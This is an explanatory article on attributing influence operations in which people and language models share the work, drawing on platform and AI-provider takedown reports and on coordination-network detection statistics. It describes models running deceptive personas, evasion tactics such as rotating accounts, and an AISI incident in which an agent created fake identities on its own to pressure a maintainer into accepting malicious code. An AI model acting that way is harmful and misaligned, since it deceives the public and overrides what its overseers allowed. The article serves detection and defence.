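# Attributing coordinated inauthentic behaviour when people and language models work together

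## What it means to attribute an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics, usually while hiding its source or who is paying for it. On social media, it typically consists of a few people running accounts with invented names and photographs, posing as ordinary citizens, local newspapers or independent experts. Attributing an operation means deciding which accounts belong to it, who runs them, and on whose behalf. The evidence is always incomplete, so attribution is a judgement, and careful investigators state how confident they are in it.

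Definitions of an influence operation differ on how much concealment they require. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, include any organised attempt to achieve an effect on a target audience, and treat manipulation as frequent but not essential. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* limits the term to efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. Attribution is hard only in the covert cases, because the operator of an overt channel, such as state television, is already known.

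### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Most published cases come from social media companies, and the term they use most is Meta's "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies it when accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them, with fake accounts at the centre. Meta long described CIB as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines CIB as "particularly sophisticated forms" of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The definition no longer mentions public debate, so in principle a network with no political aim could now qualify.

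Another change in the same policy matters more for attribution. An early version prohibited CIB "conducted on behalf of a foreign or government actor", so a breach depended on who the operation was run for. Meta later split this into foreign interference, where the operators are in a different country from their audience, and government interference, where Meta could attribute the operation to a government. Of these two categories, only foreign interference remains in the policy. Meta can therefore apply the rule once it knows where the operators are, without finding out who hired them.

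Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour targets conduct rather than opinions. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described takedowns as "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say". One reason is that influence operations mostly express opinions that real people hold, and their material is often true. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative, which a rule against false content would not have covered. In the same months, Meta removed several networks that attacked Ukraine. It also removed one that campaigned for Ukraine's military, and traced that network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria.

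Removal can also affect people who deceived nobody. Pamment and Smith recall that in 2018 Facebook took down a group that an adversary had created to start a demonstration, after hundreds of genuine people had signed up for it. Under a rule about views, those people would have been in breach as well as the impostors. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, adds that human rights law protects much of the speech that governments call harmful. But she also criticised how platforms enforce rules about behaviour. Outsiders can seldom check a finding that accounts were fake and coordinated, and she thought the effect on political speech justified much closer scrutiny.

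Platforms have publicly attributed influence operations for about nine years. In 2017 Facebook named the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts, as the source of much of the abuse around the 2016 US election. Pamment and Smith count three public takedowns in late 2017, by Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and 24 more in 2018. By 2021 Facebook alone had made over 150, according to its *Threat Report*. In August 2026 Meta put its own total in the hundreds. The networks came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135, with the most from Russia (53), Iran (41) and China (14). Companies that run language models now publish such reports too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows three reports in 2025 and includes influence operations among its seven areas of harm. Every network of coordinated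 inauthentic behaviour that Meta described in August 2026 used generative AI in some form, from a profile photograph to an automated system for producing posts.

### Which accounts, which operator, which sponsor

A claim such as "Russia ran these accounts" combines three findings: that the accounts belong together, that a certain person or firm (the operator) runs them from day to day, and that the operator works for a certain client, party or state (the sponsor). Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, separated the last two in a post on how the company investigates (Facebook, 2018). He wrote that Facebook tries to link activity to the group with operational responsibility, and then to link that group to a real-world sponsor.

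Investigators can establish that accounts are coordinated, and even who runs them, without learning who commissioned the campaign. In an invented example, sixty Facebook accounts that appear to belong to residents of a port town campaign against a new container terminal. The platform's investigators find that someone created all sixty within two days on the same four phones, and that the accounts always post in the same order. Chance does not explain this pattern, so the accounts are coordinated. One of the phones also logs in to the personal account of an employee at a small marketing firm abroad, and the firm's card paid for the campaign's adverts, so it is fairly clear that the firm runs the accounts. Who hired the firm is still unknown. A rival port would gain from delay, as would a shipping line, an opposition party, or a government that wants the trade to go elsewhere. Further study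 of the accounts will not identify the client, because that evidence is in a contract, an invoice or a conversation on a service that the platform does not run.

Knowing who benefits from an influence operation is of limited help in identifying who ran it. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) points out that several countries often have similar priorities, and that some have run false flags, which are campaigns designed to look like another country's work.

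Investigations stop at different points along this line. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 coordinated Pages and accounts but declined to name an operator. Its investigators had found an Internet Research Agency account among the administrators of one Page, and some of the methods matched the agency's. Stamos judged this evidence too weak to attribute the operation to the agency. Authentic political groups had interacted with the agency's content before, and Facebook had publicised the methods, so anyone could have copied them. Facebook removed the Pages and accounts anyway because its rules did not require it to identify the operator.

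In 2026 Meta traced a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts to individuals in Israel. It judged the network to be influence-for-hire, meaning influence operations sold as a commercial service, "likely run on behalf of a number of distinct clients", but did not name the clients. Attributions often identify the operator but not the client. Pamment and Smith studied Disinfodex, a database that then held 520 takedowns, about two-thirds of which clearly named an actor. Public relations, marketing and communications companies made up the largest group, at 21% of attributions, while governments accounted for 7%. Most of those companies presumably had a client, and Pamment and Smith conclude that only evidence from outside the platforms, such as financial trails or private messages, could confirm who it was.

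Even a known sponsor may not be closely involved in an operation. Stamos borrowed a ten-step spectrum from the security scholar Jason Healey, which runs from states that actively stop attacks launched from their territory to states whose own services carry them out. He put the 2016 hackers of Russian military intelligence at the "state-integrated" end, and reported the common view that the Internet Research Agency belonged somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (Opinio Juris, 2025) distinguishes this "technical attribution" from the question of whether a state is responsible under international law.

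### What a language model adds

In a mixed operation, people and language models share the work. Suppose three employees of the marketing firm write the main posts about the terminal, and a model turns each post into two hundred comments in the voices of different residents. Investigators now also have to find out which parts people wrote and which parts a machine wrote. This gives them some idea of how many staff the firm needed and where in the work a person was making decisions.

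Evidence that a language model wrote a text does not establish whether the account is fake, whether it belongs to a network, or who runs or sponsors it. A genuine resident may ask a chatbot to tidy up her complaint to the council, and employees can type every word of a coordinated campaign by hand. Two unconnected firms may produce similar comments because they rent the same model, while one firm may use several models and produce comments that seem to come from many unrelated people. A client who pays for a result leaves no more trace in a generated comment than in a typed one. If every network in a company's report uses generative AI, that fact does not help to tell the networks apart.

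AI may also remove clues that investigators used to have. Anthropic found in its hacking cases that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because lone individuals can now sustain campaigns that recently took a skilled team. Fluent writing in a foreign language, which once suggested a well-staffed operation, has presumably become less informative too. Evidence linking accounts to one another seems to have held up better. Meta reports that it found its 2026 networks through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis, which operators find hard to mask entirely even with AI. However, this evidence comes only from networks that Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many others escaped detection.

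### Actors, behaviour, content and reach

François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, proposed one of the two schemes that recur throughout the literature. Her 2019 scheme sorts deceptive campaigns by actor, behaviour and content. Manipulative actors knowingly conceal who they are and what they intend. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Harmful content is what the posts contain, and it is the only part every user can see. François observed that public debate in the United States had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content, which partly explains why they talked past one another.

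The scheme maps fairly well onto attribution. Whether accounts belong together is mainly a question of behaviour, the operator and sponsor are actors, and any trace of the split between human and machine writing is in the content. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) offer a newer version with four dimensions: content, actors, processes (chiefly coordination) and covertness. They warn that coordination can arise spontaneously, as when thousands of people react to the same news, and that investigators usually cannot verify intent directly. They recommend accumulating evidence rather than relying on any single indicator.

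The other scheme measures how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, set out six categories in 2020:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
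| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

If the sixty port-town accounts post only in one local Facebook group, they are in Category One. They reach Category Four if a national newspaper quotes them as residents, and Category Six if the council postpones its vote because of them. The scale relies on evidence that outsiders can see from the moment of posting, and an analyst can apply it without knowing who is responsible. It works best for operations that try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit* finds it less adequate for others, and argues that AI has made a new measure more necessary.

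### Who attributes, and what they can see

Four groups do most of the work, and each holds a different part of the evidence.

| Who | What they can see | Where their view stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social platforms | Account creation, login addresses, private groups, advertising payments | Other companies' services; contracts and bank records |
| Model providers, the companies that run language models | Customers' prompts, the model's output, account details | Much of what happens to the text afterwards; any use of open-weight models, which people download and run themselves |
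| Governments | Intercepted communications, human sources, company data under warrant, financial trails | Threats too minor to be a priority; and they publish little of what they know |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public posts, domain and company registers, sometimes leaked records | The platforms' and governments' private data |

Platforms are central to attribution because they hold almost all the technical data that influence operations leave. In First Draft's interview *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Stamos explained that a hacking attack leaves malicious software to analyse, whereas a disinformation campaign is "the technically correct use of these platforms".

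Outsiders therefore depend on the companies more than their own reports suggest. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 research reports from 2017 to 2020. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, ten added evidence to somebody else's and four made none. Often the platform had told a trusted research team about a takedown in advance, and the team then looked for public examples of the activity without seeing the technical data. So when a platform and a research group name the same culprit, both reports may rest on the same finding.

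Governments can investigate beyond the platform in ways that companies cannot, which is why Facebook passed its technical findings from July 2018 to US law enforcement. But publishing an attribution can expose a government's sources or provoke the accused. Pamment and Smith cite press reports that the European Union's diplomatic service softened a 2020 report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. They also list market access and fear of retaliatory regulation among the factors that can sway a platform's decision to name someone.

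The groups do best when they share evidence. In 2026 OpenAI gave Meta information that led it to a fabricated think tank called the International Burke Institute. The institute posed as an Israeli research body and published an index of national sovereignty, and its analysts had AI-generated faces and appeared in AI-generated videos. Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages and found links to actors in Russia, but did not name a sponsor in its public account.

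## How people and language models divide the work

Meta found generative AI in every influence operation it described in August 2026. Until recently, according to the company, only the best-resourced operators used it, and only occasionally. Operations now use it to very different degrees, which affects what traces they leave and which company holds them.

Published cases from 2025 and 2026 show four ways of dividing the work. They differ in who or what writes the posts, decides what each account does and operates the accounts.

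| Arrangement | Writes the text | Decides what each account does | Operates the accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person prompts a chatbot and posts by hand | Model, with human edits | Person | Person |
| Software calls a model | Model, in a fixed format | Person, once, when setting up the software | Software |
| A model chooses each persona's actions | Model | Model, following a description of the persona | Software |
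| Several people share one agent | Model, from stored instructions | People and the agent | People and software |

These arrangements are roughly in order from least to most automated. The shared agent is a partial exception, because in the best-documented case a committee of people still approved content. An operation can combine several arrangements.

### A person prompts a chatbot and posts by hand

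The clearest example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were producing comments about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Most of the comments defended him or attacked the Argentine legal system. Others berated the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, which had reported on the case, so OpenAI nicknamed the operation "Trolling Stone".

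The users very likely worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire operator and wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly wrote in Russian. ChatGPT translated articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish. It also wrote short general news items for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and produced comments in batches. The operation's accounts then posted those comments, mostly under articles the operation had produced.

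People apparently posted by hand to meet a quota. The user in Pakistan gave ChatGPT written instructions and asked for help carrying them out. Each fake account had to post 20 times a day, and someone wanted daily progress updates. A person running ten accounts would have to produce 200 posts a day, or about one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. Few people could write that much in a foreign language. With a model, the job becomes mostly copying, pasting and choosing where to post.

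This arrangement leaves a lot of evidence with the model provider, because staff ask the chatbot about their work as well as using it to write. OpenAI could read the quota because an employee needed help with it. Another time, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate further instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. The instructions covered the expected number of posts and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. A team that spans several countries and languages presumably passes more of its internal correspondence through a chatbot than a team in one office.

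Facebook had other evidence, some of it public. All six of the fake news Pages were registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. Four showed administrator locations in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, although one of these four listed an editorial address in Argentina. The finished articles were also public, and OpenAI found that one matched ChatGPT's output almost word for word, except that the dashes had been removed.

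Prompts can show a chain of command even when the provider sees only one account. In an operation that OpenAI called "No Bell", a single user, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to generate articles about African politics for news websites and for Facebook Pages that posed as African outlets. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian that they said came from their manager. They also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini model, so OpenAI saw only part of the production.

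The human share of the work can determine whether anyone reads the result. OpenAI found that, among comments a Russian-linked content farm had generated in one batch, some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Trolling Stone's Pages typically had only a few hundred followers, and its posts drew single-digit reactions. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because some regional news sites in Argentina carried its articles.

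In a Kenyan case found by Anthropic, the user had already decided the political message and relied on Claude for volume and a natural tone. The user had Claude turn talking points and hashtags into batches of exactly 50 tweets, most of them praising a government minister or predicting the collapse of the opposition coalition. The user also ran the same template, word for word, for Kenyan retail brands, which suggests a marketing business rather than a party office, although Anthropic could not identify the organisation responsible.

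### Software calls a model

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send requests to a model and receive the output without anyone typing into a chat window. A person writes the program and its standing prompt once, and the program can then request as many comments or articles as the operator will pay for.

The Israeli influence-for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 used one AI platform's API to write comments. Its operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts, presumably the mothers, were Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups and activists. The operators also ran clusters of cruder automated accounts that commented on the main accounts' posts. A model wrote each comment to suit the post, so the comments looked like a conversation, and this activity helped the posts reach more people. The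 network spent only about $100 on advertising. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, although some of those followers may have been the network's own.

People still had to choose a cause for each country and build main accounts that suited it. The network attacked immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia, criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, and spread partisan material in Togo and Gabon. The commenting worked the same way everywhere. Meta's investigators found the same tactics behind campaigns with nothing else in common, which supports their view that one business served several clients.

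The operators of the Mother-Child network were probably also behind a smear campaign against the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the French municipal elections of March 2026. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, judged that an Israeli company, BlackCore, was probably behind the campaign, but could not establish the operators' exact role. Meta tied the campaign to the network behind an African operation for which BlackCore had claimed credit, but did not name a culprit, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stargardter (2026) reported that Viginum's chief had seen the same method in Angola, Togo and Scotland, and Meta's list of targets for the Mother-Child network includes Angola, Togo and the United Kingdom.

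Viginum found that four of the campaign's websites shared technical features, including a server address. Images on three of them had the same author's name in their metadata. Two of the sites also used pictures from Gemini, which is weaker evidence of a link because so many people use Gemini. Just after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 fake Facebook accounts posted the same link under a candidate's post within about a minute.

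People also left traces through carelessness. Someone uploaded a screenshot of the site administrator's desktop, apparently by accident, showing several of the operator's tools and a date format unusual in France. Whoever set up a Facebook Page about Sébastien Delogu, a candidate in Marseille, misspelt his surname in the contact details.

One person with enough software can run the whole production process. Anthropic traced invented Bengali news to a single operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh. The stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Each run of the operator's program, fake_news_3.py, requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what a hundred runs would produce. The output went through fixed cloud folders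 and became audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The intended audience was rural party supporters with limited literacy. The operator's own work was to set the political line and the tone, maintain the scripts and rotate through 29 Claude accounts, which got round usage limits and made detection harder.

Several companies hold parts of the evidence in this case. Anthropic had the prompts, the script's name and the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake". Claude cannot make images, so another company's model probably drew the pictures. The video platforms have the upload times, but a scheduler set these weeks earlier, so nobody can infer the operator's working hours from them. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but could not tell which channels had published the full output. It found no proof that the party had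 directed or paid for the work.

The 29 accounts split up the volume, but they all requested the same unusual batch. Anthropic listed this output format among its published indicators, which are traces that investigators share so others can search for them. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, also used a fixed format. It had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages, always in the same data structure with three or four internal links per article. The sites looked unrelated until they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

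A model can also build the software that runs the accounts. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards for managing about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. These accounts were used partly to inflate views on a target's posts. An account that only adds views produces no text to examine, so the evidence of the model's role is in the company's code and Anthropic's records.

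### A model decides what each persona does

The software in the Bangladeshi case followed a plan that a person had fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an operation in which the model also made the moment-to-moment choices. A commercial service ran over a hundred accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona, an invented identity with its own political alignment.

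In the port-town example, one persona might be a retired docker who votes for the centre and distrusts the new terminal. When a councillor posts about the project, software sends the post and the docker's description to the model. The model decides whether the docker should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, and writes any comment. The software then carries out the choice. Claude made decisions of this kind for the real service. It also wrote replies in the persona's language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

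The Hacker News (2025), citing Anthropic's fuller report, says the operator kept the personas in structured files that recorded each one's attributes, past interactions and themes, so that each persona stayed consistent across platforms. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, while another supported political figures in Kenya. If a real user accused an account of being a bot, its instructions were to answer with humour or sarcasm.

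Here the person finds the clients, sets their objectives, designs the personas and keeps the software running, but nobody needs to read the councillor's post. The service engaged with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, and none of its content went viral. Its operator seems to have wanted accounts that built relationships over a long period, and mostly had them express moderate views.

Social platforms see the likes, shares and comments, but only the model provider and the operator have a record of the decisions to ignore a post. This matters because investigators who link accounts by shared behaviour have traditionally looked for one person's habits or one script's rules, and a model that works from a hundred different descriptions can give each account different tastes. But the accounts still serve the same clients and run on the same software, so they should keep returning to the same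 subjects, and the operator's infrastructure may connect them.

Anthropic thought the campaigns were consistent with state-affiliated work but could not confirm that any state was involved. It could see every decision the model made, but this did not show who was paying for the campaigns.

It is hard to tell how common this arrangement is. Meta judged in August 2026 that threat actors had not yet made extensive use of agents (models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still hindered them. A month later, Anthropic reported that operators were moving from individual prompts towards stored files that guide a model over hundreds of sessions. The two companies look at different stages of the work, and Anthropic's cases include many operations that never gained an audience.

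### Several people share one agent

The most elaborate example of stored instructions in Anthropic's 2026 report concerns the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Several people used one Claude-based agent named "Viktor". Each person had a separate workspace with long-term memory files, which the agent consulted whenever it worked. Over time the users added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing every session. One user loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

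People controlled what was published, with drafts passing from correctors to managers and a committee approving content. The agent did much more than draft. The users had it read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware of it. Elsewhere in the operation, an automated system coordinated when networks of Instagram accounts posted.

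The Claude accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so the usual method of linking accounts, through something like a common login or address, would have failed. Anthropic instead linked the activity to the MEK and the NCRI because the same playbook appeared in every workspace, the users repeatedly referred to the movement's leadership and to "our contract", and at least four of them worked for official NCRI media outlets. Anthropic considered central tasking likely but could not verify how much central control there was.

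A shared playbook is good evidence that people received the same instructions, but weaker evidence that they answer to the same boss, because files are easy to copy. Anthropic reports that one operator in its 2026 cases was building a course to teach this kind of workflow. Two graduates of such a course might have nearly identical memory files and no other connection. In the MEK case, the users' jobs at NCRI outlets make this explanation less plausible.

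Anthropic observed that people producing content from central files need not coordinate with or even know one another, so a worker who talks to a journalist may be unable to name any colleagues. But the file itself can be very informative. In another case, a single user ran an agent persona called "Deadshot" from a master file that set out a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked that operation to UAE officials with high confidence.

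Models can also take over some of the supervision. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran a pro-Russian content operation through a local radio station. The operator used Claude to write staff contracts that required political loyalty, to score employees' articles against set criteria, and to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss.

### Why "bot" and "troll" no longer sort the accounts

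Investigators used to divide suspicious accounts into bots, which software runs, and trolls, which people run under false identities, often for pay. They expected bots to repeat themselves, post in bursts, have little account history and be unable to hold a conversation. They expected trolls to argue convincingly, but each troll needed wages and sleep, so a large output implied a large staff.

The cases above fit neither set of expectations. The accounts in Trolling Stone had human operators, like trolls, but a machine wrote their comments. The accounts that commented in the Mother-Child network were automated, yet their comments suited the posts they answered. The personas of 2025 could respond to an accusation with a joke, although no person had read the accusation. In Bangladesh, one operator produced several hundred long stories that a reader might reasonably have taken for a newsroom's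 work.

Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Puppets or partners?* that specialists in bot detection had already flagged hybrid accounts, or "cyborgs", in 2016 and 2017 as a type that their systems could not handle. Switching between human-like and bot-like behaviour does not show that an account is deceptive. They cite a study of 3.1 million Twitter users by Ng and colleagues, who found that the accounts that switched typically belonged to genuine activists and public figures who automated some of their posting.

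Kunst and colleagues classify accounts by whether the identity behind them is real and whether a machine produced their messages, instead of simply dividing them into humans and bots.

| | Machine-generated messages | Messages that people write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake identity | Bot network | Troll farm |
| Verified identity | "Cyborg propaganda" | Grassroots action |

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post what a central system writes for them. A campaign app sends out a directive, a model turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of a particular supporter, and the supporters publish them from their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that one such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. In their view, the deception lies in hiding the central direction, since the posters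 are who they claim to be. Meta's rule centres on false identities, so it would probably miss these campaigns. Such campaigns are also harder to condemn, and Kunst and colleagues consider the possibility that the tools let ordinary citizens pool their influence against richer opponents.

Their scheme is an improvement, but it still assigns each account to a single category. Trolling Stone was partly a troll farm, because people ran the fake accounts, and partly a bot network, because a model wrote the text. The MEK-linked agent used a copy of a real man's account, so the identity was both genuine and stolen. An operator can also let the model answer one comment and write the next reply personally. For attribution, it is more useful to ask separately who or what wrote the text, chose the action and operated the account. Each answer helps identify which company is likely to hold a record of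 that task.

All of these categories assume that a person meant to deceive, but a group of fake accounts working together no longer proves this. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an agent with open internet access and some safety filters off. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had instructed the agent to deceive.

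## Linking accounts by timing and shared behaviour

Whether people or language models run them, the accounts in an influence operation serve the same purpose, so they tend to post, repost, reply and go quiet in more similar ways than independent people would. Investigators use this similarity to link the accounts. It is a behavioural signal, meaning evidence from what accounts do rather than what they say, so it can remain useful when a model gives every account its own wording. Investigators usually use a coordination network, a graph that joins accounts whose behaviour is more similar than chance would explain.

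### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a procedure that researchers still use or compare their own methods against. The investigator first guesses how the operation works. If they suspect that accounts are boosting certain posts, for example, they compare what those accounts repost. Pacheco and colleagues tried five behaviours on Twitter data: swapping account names, posting the same images, using the same hashtags in the same order, retweeting the same posts and being active at the same times. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists others, such as sharing the same link or replying to the same post. The investigator then drops accounts with too little activity to compare. For retweets, Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten per account.

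The next step is to give rare actions more weight, because it means little that two accounts shared something that everyone shared. In the standard formula, TF-IDF, which comes from text search, the weight of item i for account a is

w(a, i) = n(a, i) × log(N / d(i))

where n(a, i) is the number of times the account shared the item, N is the number of accounts in the data and d(i) is the number of accounts that shared the item. In the port-town example, suppose the data cover 1,000 accounts. If 500 of them shared the council's announcement, each share of it weighs log 2, or 0.69. If only four shared an obscure blog post, each share of that weighs log 250, or 5.5.

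Each account now has a list of weights, one per item, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(a, b) = Σ w(a, i) w(b, i) / [√Σ w(a, i)² × √Σ w(b, i)²]

The sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts shared the council's announcement and each also shared a different obscure blog post. Their similarity would be 0.5 without weights and about 0.02 with them. If they had shared the same blog post, their similarity would be 1. For images, Pacheco and colleagues used the simpler Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items both accounts shared by the number that either shared.

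Many pairs of accounts have a little in common, so the investigator sets a threshold and deletes the weaker links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of links for images and the strongest 0.5% for retweets and timing. Accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster, so two accounts in the same cluster may have little in common.

A threshold that keeps a fixed share of the strongest links always leaves some, even when no accounts are coordinated. If 1,000 accounts were independent but every pair was slightly similar, the strongest 0.5% would still be about 2,500 links. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend that someone review the accounts and their posts before drawing conclusions. They also tuned their settings to avoid false alarms, which meant missing some coordinated accounts.

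The procedure doesn't use the opinions that accounts express, so it tends to find coordination on every side of an argument. Among 2,945 accounts that posted images about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found 315 in three suspicious clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The procedure finds accounts run by people as well as by software. In two of the three case studies where they could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts human-like scores.

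### How often strangers coincide

Chance is easier to calculate for timing than for most behaviours. Suppose 1,000 unconnected people each share the same link once, at a random moment during ten hours. The probability that two of them do so within a window w of each other is

p = 1 − (1 − w/T)²

where T is the ten hours. For a window of 60 seconds, w/T is 1/600 and p is about 0.0033, or one in 300. A thousand people make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so about 1,660 pairs of complete strangers share the link within a minute of each other. One coincidence of this kind is therefore worthless as evidence.

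Repeated coincidences are a different matter. If the same people share 20 links in this way, the number of times that a given pair coincides follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least 5) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k from 5 to 20

The probability that a given pair of accounts coincides five or more times by chance is about 6 in a billion, so the expected number of such pairs among all 499,500 is 0.003. By contrast, if the sixty port-town accounts always post within a minute of one another, each of their 1,770 pairs coincides 20 times.

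If the operation staggers its posts, the investigator needs a wider window to catch them. With a one-hour window, p rises to 0.19, and about a third of all pairs coincide at least five times by chance.

| Links that a pair shared close together, out of 20 | Pairs expected by chance, 60-second window | Pairs expected by chance, one-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 32,000 | 492,000 |
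| At least 2 | 1,000 | 457,000 |
| At least 3 | 20 | 380,000 |
| At least 5 | 0.003 | 163,000 |
| At least 14 | Practically none | 0.5 |

The 1,770 pairs from the port town would be hidden among 163,000 innocent pairs. The investigator can pick them out by requiring 14 coincidences instead of five, but only if the accounts have at least 14 links in common. When accounts stagger their posts, the investigator therefore needs more evidence to reach the same conclusion. If the accounts spread their posts as widely as everyone else does, timing provides no information, and the investigator has to rely on another behaviour, such as all sixty accounts choosing the same 20 links.

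### Traces of shifts, scripts and schedulers

People who are paid to post tend to do so during office hours where they work, which may be the middle of the night where their personas supposedly live, and to stop at weekends. Public holidays can narrow down the location further, because dozens of countries share a time zone but few have the same holiday calendar. If sixty supposed residents of the port town all fall silent on a day that only one distant country observes, the investigator has a useful lead. Quotas can also reveal paid posters, because ordinary users' daily totals vary a great deal, while the totals of staff who must make 20 posts a day, as in the Trolling Stone operation, would cluster around 20.

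It is easy to read too much into these patterns. Many genuine users post only from their desks, a firm may have its staff work hours that suit the audience's time zone, and freelancers can work whenever they like. Operators can also schedule posts to appear later than they were made, as the Bangladeshi operator did with videos.

Investigators can link accounts that go quiet at the same time, as well as accounts that become active at the same time. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It resumed more than a month later with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta did not explain the pause, but independent users are unlikely to have stopped and restarted together.

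Matching wording and close timing can together help show that people worked from a shared script. CopyCop is a Russian operation that runs fake news websites. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* reports that two influencers who promoted its material posted the same script, word for word, within 20 minutes of each other. The timing alone would be weak evidence of coordination. But two people do not independently write the same paragraph, and the short gap makes it less likely that one copied the other's post.

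Similar wording is harder to interpret than identical wording. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, compared accounts by the similarity of their text. The six most connected accounts had posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns each. Two of them had posted exactly the same text only twice, which DFRLab took as a sign that they were coordinated but not automated. The accounts do seem to have been coordinated, but the evidence against automation is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. Varied wording then suggested that a person had retyped or edited each message, whereas a program that calls a language model now produces the same variation.

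Software also leaves regular patterns that people would struggle to reproduce. In August 2025 the analysis firm Graphika identified 11 websites that published AI-generated summaries and translations of material from CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. According to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*, the sites' posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute. A program probably fetched each item as soon as it appeared. The match links the sites to one another and identifies the source of their text, but it does not establish who runs them, because anyone can write a program that copies a broadcaster. A French government agency later identified 13 sites and concluded that CGTN managed them.

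A shared posting schedule doesn't reveal a motive either. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that posted AI-generated political videos in sync and copied one another's material. They mimicked news reports and sometimes inserted invented events. On those facts alone, they could have been a state's propaganda outlets, but DFRLab concluded that the aim was to collect views cheaply.

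### Why genuine crowds look coordinated

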